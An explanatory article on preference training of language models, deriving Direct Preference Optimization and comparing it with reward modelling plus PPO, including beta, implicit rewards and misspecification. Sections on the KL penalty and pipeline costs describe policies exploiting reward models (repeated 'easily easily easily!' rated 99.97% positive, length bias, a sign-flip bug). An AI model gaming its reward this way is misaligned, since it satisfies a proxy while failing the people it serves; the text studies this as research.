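# Direct Preference Optimization compared with reward modelling plus PPO, and its limits when quality has several aspects

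## How were language models trained on human preferences before DPO?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a replacement for most of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT. In RLHF, developers first train a separate network to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the separate network and trains the language model directly on the judgements, with a single loss function. Researchers have disagreed since then about whether DPO produces equally good models. They also disagree about the judgements themselves, because an answer can be accurate but long-winded, or safe but unhelpful, and marking one answer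 as better doesn't record these differences. Both disagreements depend on details of RLHF.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Given a prompt, the pretrained model assigns each possible answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a probability distribution over possible actions is called a policy, so in this field "the policy" means the language model being trained.

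A language model can predict text well and still be a poor assistant. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample prompts, and further training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers. However, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the SFT loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the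 wrong synonym. It also trains the model to imitate weak demonstrations as well as strong ones.

Another kind of data comes from comparisons, in which a labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt and its two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, are called a preference pair. Rafailov and colleagues note that people can often provide these judgements more easily than expert demonstrations, and Stiennon and colleagues expect the advantage to grow on tasks where writing a good answer takes great skill or a lot of time.

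In principle, a mark out of ten carries more information than a comparison. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking for such marks in an early version of their work on GPT-2, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, but gave it up. Two good labellers would use the scale differently. Marks bunched around values like 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass quality checks by guessing. Marks also drifted over time, as labellers got used to the model's improving answers during training. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers.

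Labellers can also produce many comparisons with little extra effort, because most of their work is reading the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked each labeller to rank between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Labellers still disagree when comparing answers, and those who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

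### Turning comparisons into a score

With labels this noisy, the pipeline needs a statistical account of how a judgement comes about. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

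Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change this formula's predictions, so the data can't determine the absolute level of the scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also gives each answer a single number, so it can't represent circular preferences, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

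Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers train a network to estimate them. This network is the reward model. They usually take a copy of the SFT model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

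where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the label the human actually chose. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the pair contributes a loss of 0.69. If it puts the chosen answer two points ahead, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it puts the rejected answer two points ahead, the loss is 2.13. Most of the correction therefore comes from pairs that the network orders wrongly.

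The reward model is trained on comparisons between answers, but it then scores one answer at a time. Xiao and Zhu stress this change in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026) because the next stage uses the scores as a continuous signal, not just as a ranking.

Reward models can predict the preferences of labellers they were not trained on, but they also make systematic errors. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and tested reward models on the group left out of training. The models predicted these labellers' preferences 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on, which is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model favoured longer summaries, a bias that a policy could exploit. They had people make small edits to improve summaries. When the edits also made a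 summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version in 76.4% of cases and the reward model in only 62.6%.

### The objective of the second stage

The reward model now stands in for the labellers, and training shifts the policy $\pi_\theta$ towards answers that score well. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

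The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen model that is normally the SFT model from which the policy started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved as the average, over its answers, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two distributions match. The coefficient β sets how strong this penalty is.

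Without the first term, the best policy would be the reference model itself, so training would not improve on imitation. Dropping the second can let the policy earn a high reward for nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 without the KL penalty to continue stories in a positive tone, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. The model produced strings like "easily easily easily!" whatever the story was about, and the classifier rated them 99.97% positive.

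A reward model trained on human labels has the same weakness. It is trained on only certain kinds of answer, and its scores are unreliable on others. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries against one of their reward models with weaker and weaker KL penalties, human ratings rose at first and then fell, until the model's scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this failure reward over-optimisation and gives the KL penalty as the usual remedy. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximise the score could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

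The penalty may only slow the process down. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, which let the experimenters measure true quality throughout training. For a given distance from the initial model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty was equivalent to stopping training early. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

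Choosing β is difficult too. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target distance.

### One PPO update

Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly, because the policy produces an answer by sampling discrete tokens and gradients cannot pass through the sampling step. Developers therefore used reinforcement learning, which needs only sampled answers and their rewards. The algorithm they used most often was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had designed for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

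At the start of each update, the current policy writes an answer to every prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores each finished answer. The algorithm then subtracts the KL penalty, $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, from the score. In practice, it applies this penalty token by token.

A single score for a whole answer gives little information about which tokens were responsible for it. PPO therefore uses another network, the value network, to estimate the remaining reward at each point in the answer. A token's advantage is the reward that followed it minus the reward the value network had predicted. Suppose that halfway through an answer the value network predicts a final reward of 0.4, and the answer goes on to receive 1.0. The next token gets an advantage of roughly +0.6, and training should make it more likely. Implementations blend such estimates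 over several steps to reduce noise. The value network is trained alongside the policy to predict the actual rewards more accurately.

Then comes the step itself. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, and let $\hat A_t$ be the token's advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

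With $\epsilon=0.2$, the objective gives no further credit for raising a good token's probability by more than 20%, or for lowering a bad token's by more than 20%. This clipping makes it reasonably safe to take several passes over the same batch, which is useful because new answers are slow to generate. The algorithm then discards the batch, and the updated policy generates a new one. Ziegler and colleagues used two million answers in this way.

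Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, it was −0.39, worse than acting at random. These results illustrate why PPO uses clipping, but they don't measure how much it helps a language model, because the policies were tiny networks controlling robot limbs.

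PPO for language models limits changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping limits how far each step moves the policy from its recent version (the old policy), while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the reference model. Xiao and Zhu use one symbol for both the old policy and the reference model, which makes the two limits easy to confuse. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the original definition of the ratio, which compares the current policy with the old one.

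### What the pipeline costs

The second stage uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Training updates only the policy and the value network, but all four have to run. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, all four were the same size, so training a 6.7-billion-parameter model required networks totalling about 27 billion parameters.

Attempts to economise by merging networks went badly. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to let the policy and the reward model share parameters, and failed because the data were so lopsided, with at most 60,000 labelled examples for one job and two million sampled answers for the other. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value network separate because its early updates could damage the pretrained policy. Ouyang and colleagues saved on size instead. They paired a policy of 175 billion parameters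 with a reward model of 6 billion, partly to save compute and partly because training a reward model of 175 billion could be unstable. (Later algorithms such as GRPO drop the value network.)

PPO takes extra time as well as memory. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that DPO avoids the slow step of sampling new answers during training, and doesn't require training a reward model or value network. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, and thousands of hours of labelling. DPO would still have needed the labelling, since it also uses preference pairs.

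PPO took much more computation than supervised fine-tuning, but little compared with pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, about twelve times the 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning, while pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. PPO was therefore a small addition for a company that had already pretrained its own model, but it could be most of the computation for a university group starting from someone else's. The extra training was worthwhile for the company, since labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger.

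People complain that this kind of training is unstable partly because many things can go wrong together. An error in the reward model spreads to the value network, then to the advantages and the policy, which may then produce answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. Simple bugs can also cause failures. Ziegler and colleagues report that a coding mistake at OpenAI flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent while training favoured whatever labellers rated lowest. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the model was soon writing only that. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

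Rafailov and colleagues called the RLHF pipeline complex and often unstable, and offered DPO as a "single stage" approach. They divide the older pipeline into three phases: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward modelling and reinforcement learning. DPO merges the last two, the pair usually meant by "two-stage RLHF". It keeps supervised fine-tuning because its loss still needs a reference model to measure the policy against. Where no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues first make one by fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone.

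## How does DPO turn two training stages into one loss?

Two-stage RLHF fits a reward to preference pairs, then searches for a policy that scores well on it. The search is the computationally demanding part, but the problem has an exact solution that fits on one line. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had derived this solution, and Rafailov and colleagues inverted it to show that every policy is the best one for some reward. Developers can therefore write the reward model's loss in terms of the policy and train the policy on that loss directly.

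### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward $r$. The second stage maximises the average of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

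The term $r/\beta$ equals $\log\exp(r/\beta)$, so it can move inside the first logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the denominator. The product $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't add up to one, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their sum fixes this:

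$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, only the KL divergence matters. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Lambert (2025) sets out every line of this algebra in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

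Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to $Z=2.79$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the best policy's probabilities, 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The answer that was least likely under the reference model is now the most likely, but the other two remain possible.

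$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, and a real prompt has far too many to add up. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, which makes the formula hard to use directly. PPO never computes this sum and instead moves towards the best policy by trial and error.

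### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In the three-answer example, the first term is −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding $\log Z=1.03$ to each recovers the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

The intractable $Z(x)$ is still there, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it:

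$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Everything on the right is now easy to compute, because a language model can readily give the probability of a particular answer. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and takes the negative log of this probability:

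$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

This is the reward model's loss with one substitution. The separate network's score $r_\phi(x,y)$ has given way to the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

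An answer's implicit reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely.

This loss fits a reward to labels, as the first stage does, and also makes the second stage unnecessary. Putting $\hat r_\theta$ into the formula for the best policy gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\pi_\theta$, with $Z(x)=1$, so the policy is the best one for its own implicit reward whatever its weights. Improving the reward therefore improves the policy at the same time. Lambert remarks that DPO trains both a reward model and a policy, though people often think it trains a policy instead of a reward model.

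$Z(x)$ cancels because the preference model depends only on differences between rewards. If a labeller's choice also depended on how good the two answers were in absolute terms, $Z(x)$ would stay in the formula and the loss would be as hard to compute as before. $Z(x)$ also cancels in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to full rankings, although Lambert says that developers use this version much less.

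SLiC-HF came before DPO, and Lambert considers it the first method to train a policy on preferences without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes its loss as having two terms. The first penalises the policy unless the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a fixed margin, and the second keeps the policy imitating good answers. The loss contains no reference model. DPO's loss does include a comparison with a reference model, which follows from the KL penalty in the original objective, so DPO needs no extra term to keep the policy close to that model.

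### Rewards that differ only by prompt

The implicit rewards in the three-answer example were −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, each 1.03 below the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so the gaps between answers are correct. Rafailov and colleagues show that such a shift makes no difference. They call two reward functions equivalent if $r(x,y)-r'(x,y)=f(x)$, which means that the difference between them may depend on the prompt but not on the answer.

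Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. They also have the same best policy. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies both $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, so the answers' probabilities don't change.

Theorem 1 in the DPO paper shows that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, provided β is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The proof takes any reward in the class and subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$. The result is still in the class because the subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, and the formula for the reward shows that the result has the right form. The paper also proves that each class contains only one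 such reward, since any other would need probabilities that don't add up to one.

The theorem shows that DPO loses no generality by writing the reward as a log-ratio. For any pattern of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward can express, some policy expresses the same pattern and is also the policy that an ideal second stage would have found. But the theorem allows the policy to be any distribution over answers. A particular network may not be able to represent the right one, and training on a finite set of pairs may not find it, so DPO and the two-stage method can produce different policies in practice.

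Rafailov and colleagues also use equivalence to explain some of PPO's instability. A reward model may score every answer to one prompt around 5 and every answer to another around −5. These levels don't affect the best policy, but they add noise to PPO's gradient estimates unless something subtracts them. PPO uses a value network for this, but the network can be hard to train. The DPO loss needs no correction because it compares two answers to the same prompt, so the level cancels. The argument is theoretical, and the paper includes no experiment that isolates the effect.

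### What a gradient step does

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, which gives the gradient of the DPO loss:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

(One derivation in the paper's appendix swaps the chosen and rejected answers. The version in its main text matches the one here.)

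Each training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, weights the pair by the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong label. The weight is 0.88 when the rejected answer's implicit reward is two points higher than the chosen answer's. When it is two points lower, the weight is 0.12 and the pair has little further effect.

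In an example with one pair and β = 0.1, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. The two answers therefore have equal implicit rewards, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), making it about seven times as likely as before, while that of the rejected answer has fallen by 3 nats, making it about a twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are now 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The model gives the correct label a probability of 62%, the loss has fallen to 0.474 and the weight to 0.378. The loss depends only on the 5-nat gap between the two changes, so it would be the same if the chosen answer had lost 1 nat and the rejected one 6.

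The margin measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not which answer is now more likely under the policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a change in relative odds. In this example, the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. If the rejected answer had been 1,000 times more likely than the chosen one under the reference model, it would still be almost seven times more likely under the policy, even though the implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly.

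At β = 0.1, the loss on this pair would fall to 0.1 only when the gap reached about 22.5 nats, which would multiply the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by nearly six billion. Small changes per token can add up to a gap this large, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If both answers are 100 tokens long, it would be enough to make each token of the chosen answer about 12% more likely and each token of the rejected answer less likely by a similar factor.

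The same sum gives the implicit reward a value for each token, although the original derivation treats a whole answer as a single action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) later derived the same loss for a model that chooses one token at a time. The unknown term in their version is the total future reward expected at the start of the answer, which cancels as $Z(x)$ does because both answers start from the same prompt. They conclude that DPO can learn which tokens deserve the credit for a preferred answer, even though the labels only compare complete answers.

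### Why the weight matters

A simpler method would raise the log-probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one, without any weight. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of this, known as unlikelihood training, and found that it could make the model degenerate. Asked to summarise a Reddit post, the model wrote a few relevant words and then repeated "when" until the output ended. The results were so poor that they left the method out of their comparisons on summarisation and dialogue.

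The likely cause is that a log-probability has no lower limit. An unweighted loss can always fall further by making the rejected answer less likely, so training keeps damaging the model long after it has learned the preference. In DPO the weight shrinks as the margin grows, so the pair gradually stops affecting training. The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak, though. The paper shows two sample outputs from unlikelihood training but doesn't report a run of DPO with only the weight removed.

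A later experiment suggests that removing the weight doesn't always ruin the model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) rescales the DPO loss so that it approaches an unweighted objective as β goes to zero, and trains models at that limit. These runs were less stable than any with a positive β, but the models still learned to separate chosen from rejected answers on held-out pairs. The damage from an unweighted loss probably depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

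### The training loop

In code, DPO looks much like ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that each example contains two answers:

```
reference = frozen copy of the SFT model
policy    = trainable copy of the SFT model

for each batch of preference pairs (prompt, chosen, rejected):
    # log-probability of an answer = sum over its tokens
    gain_chosen   = logprob(policy, prompt, chosen)
                    - logprob(reference, prompt, chosen)
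    gain_rejected = logprob(policy, prompt, rejected)
                    - logprob(reference, prompt, rejected)

    margin = beta * (gain_chosen - gain_rejected)
    loss   = average of -log(sigmoid(margin))
    take one gradient step on the policy to reduce loss
```

The loop only computes the probability of each of these existing answers under the two models. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, a β of 0.1 and a learning rate that rose gradually to one millionth over the first 150 steps. For summarisation they raised β to 0.5. Lambert recalls that after the paper came out in May 2023, researchers took some time to find suitable data and settings for DPO, in particular its surprisingly low learning rates.

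Because the reference model and the answers in the dataset never change, developers can run the reference model over all the pairs once, store the log-probabilities and remove the model from memory before training starts. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory use.

### What β does

In the two-stage objective, β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a small β makes $\exp(r/\beta)$ sharper, so the best policy concentrates on high-reward answers and moves further from the reference model, while a large β keeps it close. In the three-answer example, the best answer has a probability of 0.53 when β is 1. This rises to 0.80 at β = 0.5 and falls to 0.26 at β = 5, not far above the reference model's 0.2.

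In the DPO loss, the same β multiplies the difference between the two log-ratios. For an implicit reward gap of one point, that difference must be 10 nats at β = 0.1, but only 2 nats at β = 0.5. With a smaller β, the policy therefore has to move further from the reference model to fit the same labels.

Kruzhilov shows that β in the DPO loss is the strength of the KL penalty divided by the amount of noise in the labellers' choices. The usual derivation sets the noise to one. Doubling both the penalty and the noise would leave the loss unchanged, so a developer can't determine the two separately from preference pairs alone.

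The parameter β also multiplies the gradient. At the start of training, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap in nats is β/2, so a smaller β means smaller steps as well as a more distant target. Kruzhilov tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2%. The policy ended up furthest from the reference model at β = 0.002, with a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, against 0.54 at β = 0.01. At the smallest β, 0.0005, the policy hardly moved, although in theory it should have moved the furthest.

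Lambert describes β as setting the KL divergence in DPO, since training moves the policy towards the optimum for that β. Kruzhilov's results are consistent with this description of the optimum, but they show that a real run can stop far short of it. The practical effect is probably modest at common settings. The turning point in these experiments was at a β slightly under 0.003, far below the usual 0.1, and above it a larger β did keep the policy closer to the reference model. Optimisers such as AdamW, which adjust step sizes to the recent size of the gradients, also hide part of the effect. The models were small, and Kruzhilov fine-tuned them with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights.

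Choosing β by comparing losses may be a more common mistake. The loss depends only on β times the gap in nats, so a small β with a large gap can give the same loss as a large β with a small gap. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were almost identical, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant makes it possible to tell such runs apart by their losses, without changing the optimum. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that this gives better models than ordinary DPO with a well-chosen learning rate.

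### The implicit reward as a reward model

After training, the policy and the reference model can together score any answer, as a separate reward model would. The two kinds of score may not be interchangeable, though Theorem 1 might suggest they are, because networks trained on the same data can generalise differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared them using the same starting models, preference pairs and loss, so that only the way of computing the score differed. An explicit (separate) reward model computes it from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit one (the policy with its reference model) uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

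In one experiment by Razin and colleagues, the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected answers disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. The paper's analysis of the training dynamics suggests that this happens because making some tokens more likely can make others less likely in the same position, including tokens that mean the same thing.

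This test was artificial and used only eight written answers. On a large set of chat preferences, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the explicit reward models again did better on paraphrased and translated answers, and also on ordinary test answers. The implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. So an implicit reward depends more on exact wording, but it isn't worse in every setting.

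Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it couldn't produce a single correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward measures a change in probability. Training can make a correct answer hundreds of times more likely and still leave it so improbable that the model never writes it.

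### What DPO removes and what it keeps

| Component | Two-stage RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained by reinforcement learning | Trained directly on preference pairs |
| Reference model | Runs on newly sampled answers | Runs once on the dataset, if its outputs are stored |
| Reward network | Separate network | None |
| Value network | Trained alongside the policy | None |
| Sampling during training | New answers for every batch | None |
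| KL penalty | Subtracted from the reward | Built into the loss through the log-ratios |
| Preference pairs | Needed for the reward model | Needed for the policy |
| Bradley–Terry assumption | In the reward model's loss | In the policy's loss |

DPO needs two networks instead of PPO's four, or one if developers store the reference model's log-probabilities. But DPO doesn't sample new answers during training, so it can't use unlabelled prompts as PPO does. PPO can learn from them because its reward model can score answers to prompts that no labeller has seen. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiments, only PPO used extra Reddit posts in this way.

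The preference pairs should ideally come from the reference model. In the paper's procedure, the reference model generates two answers to each prompt, and people choose between them. Developers often prefer to reuse public datasets, whose answers may come from other models. The loss is just as easy to compute on those answers, but they may be unlike anything the policy would generate.

DPO also keeps the assumption that one hidden score per answer explains the labellers' choices. That score is the implicit reward, though no separate network produces it. If labellers preferred one answer for its accuracy and another for its brevity, the loss treats both choices as evidence about the same score.

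## When is DPO really equivalent to the two-stage method?

Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO and the two-stage method have the same ideal solution, but their proof assumes the policy can be any distribution over answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a policy tabular, because it amounts to a table with a separately adjustable probability for every answer to every prompt. A real language model has much less freedom, because even billions of weights are far fewer than the possible answers to a single prompt. Changing the weights to make one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others.

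The first step in deriving DPO assumes that the policy can be any distribution. The formula for the best policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, gives the best of all possible distributions. If the network can't represent that distribution, the best policy it can represent is a different one, and the formula no longer relates that policy to the reward. DPO still uses the formula to replace the reward with a log-ratio. The model is then misspecified, which means that no setting of its parameters matches the truth. The reward model in the two-stage method can also be misspecified, since it too is a network of limited capacity.

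### Which network is too weak?

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assumed unlimited preference pairs, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and perfect optimisation, so any difference must come from what the networks can represent. They judged each policy by the second-stage objective, with the true reward in place of the learned one.

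| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equal, and both optimal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy is too weak** | Two-stage method at least as good | Either can win |

If both networks are adequate, the reward model recovers the true reward and the second stage finds the best policy, which also has the lowest DPO loss. Online DPO, a variant that collects labels on answers from the current policy, has the same solution. With a sampling scheme called PILAF, its loss also approximates the second-stage objective during training, although the approximation can get worse as rewards get larger.

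An example from Shi and colleagues shows what happens when the policy is too weak. A prompt has three possible answers with true rewards of 12, 12 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. An unrestricted policy would divide almost all its probability between the two good answers. But this policy has only one adjustable number, $x$, between −4 and 4, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{x/2}$, $e^{-x/2}$ and 1. It can't favour both good answers over the bad one, because any $x$ that makes one of them more likely than the bad answer makes the other less likely.

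It does best by choosing one good answer and sacrificing the other. At $x=4$ the probabilities are 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12, so the bad answer's probability has dropped from 33% to 12%. The two-stage method finds either this policy or its mirror image at $x=-4$. Both score 9.9 after the KL penalty, compared with 8.0 for the reference model.

DPO stays at $x=0$. Comparisons of the first answer with the third favour a higher $x$, comparisons of the second with the third favour a lower $x$ equally strongly, and the two good answers tie. The DPO loss is therefore lowest when the policy equals the reference model. Minimising this loss means matching all the preference probabilities as closely as possible, and the policy that fits them best overall need not have a high reward.

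Online DPO with PILAF sampling also ends at $x=0$ in this example, so fresh labels don't reliably close the gap when the policy is too weak. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

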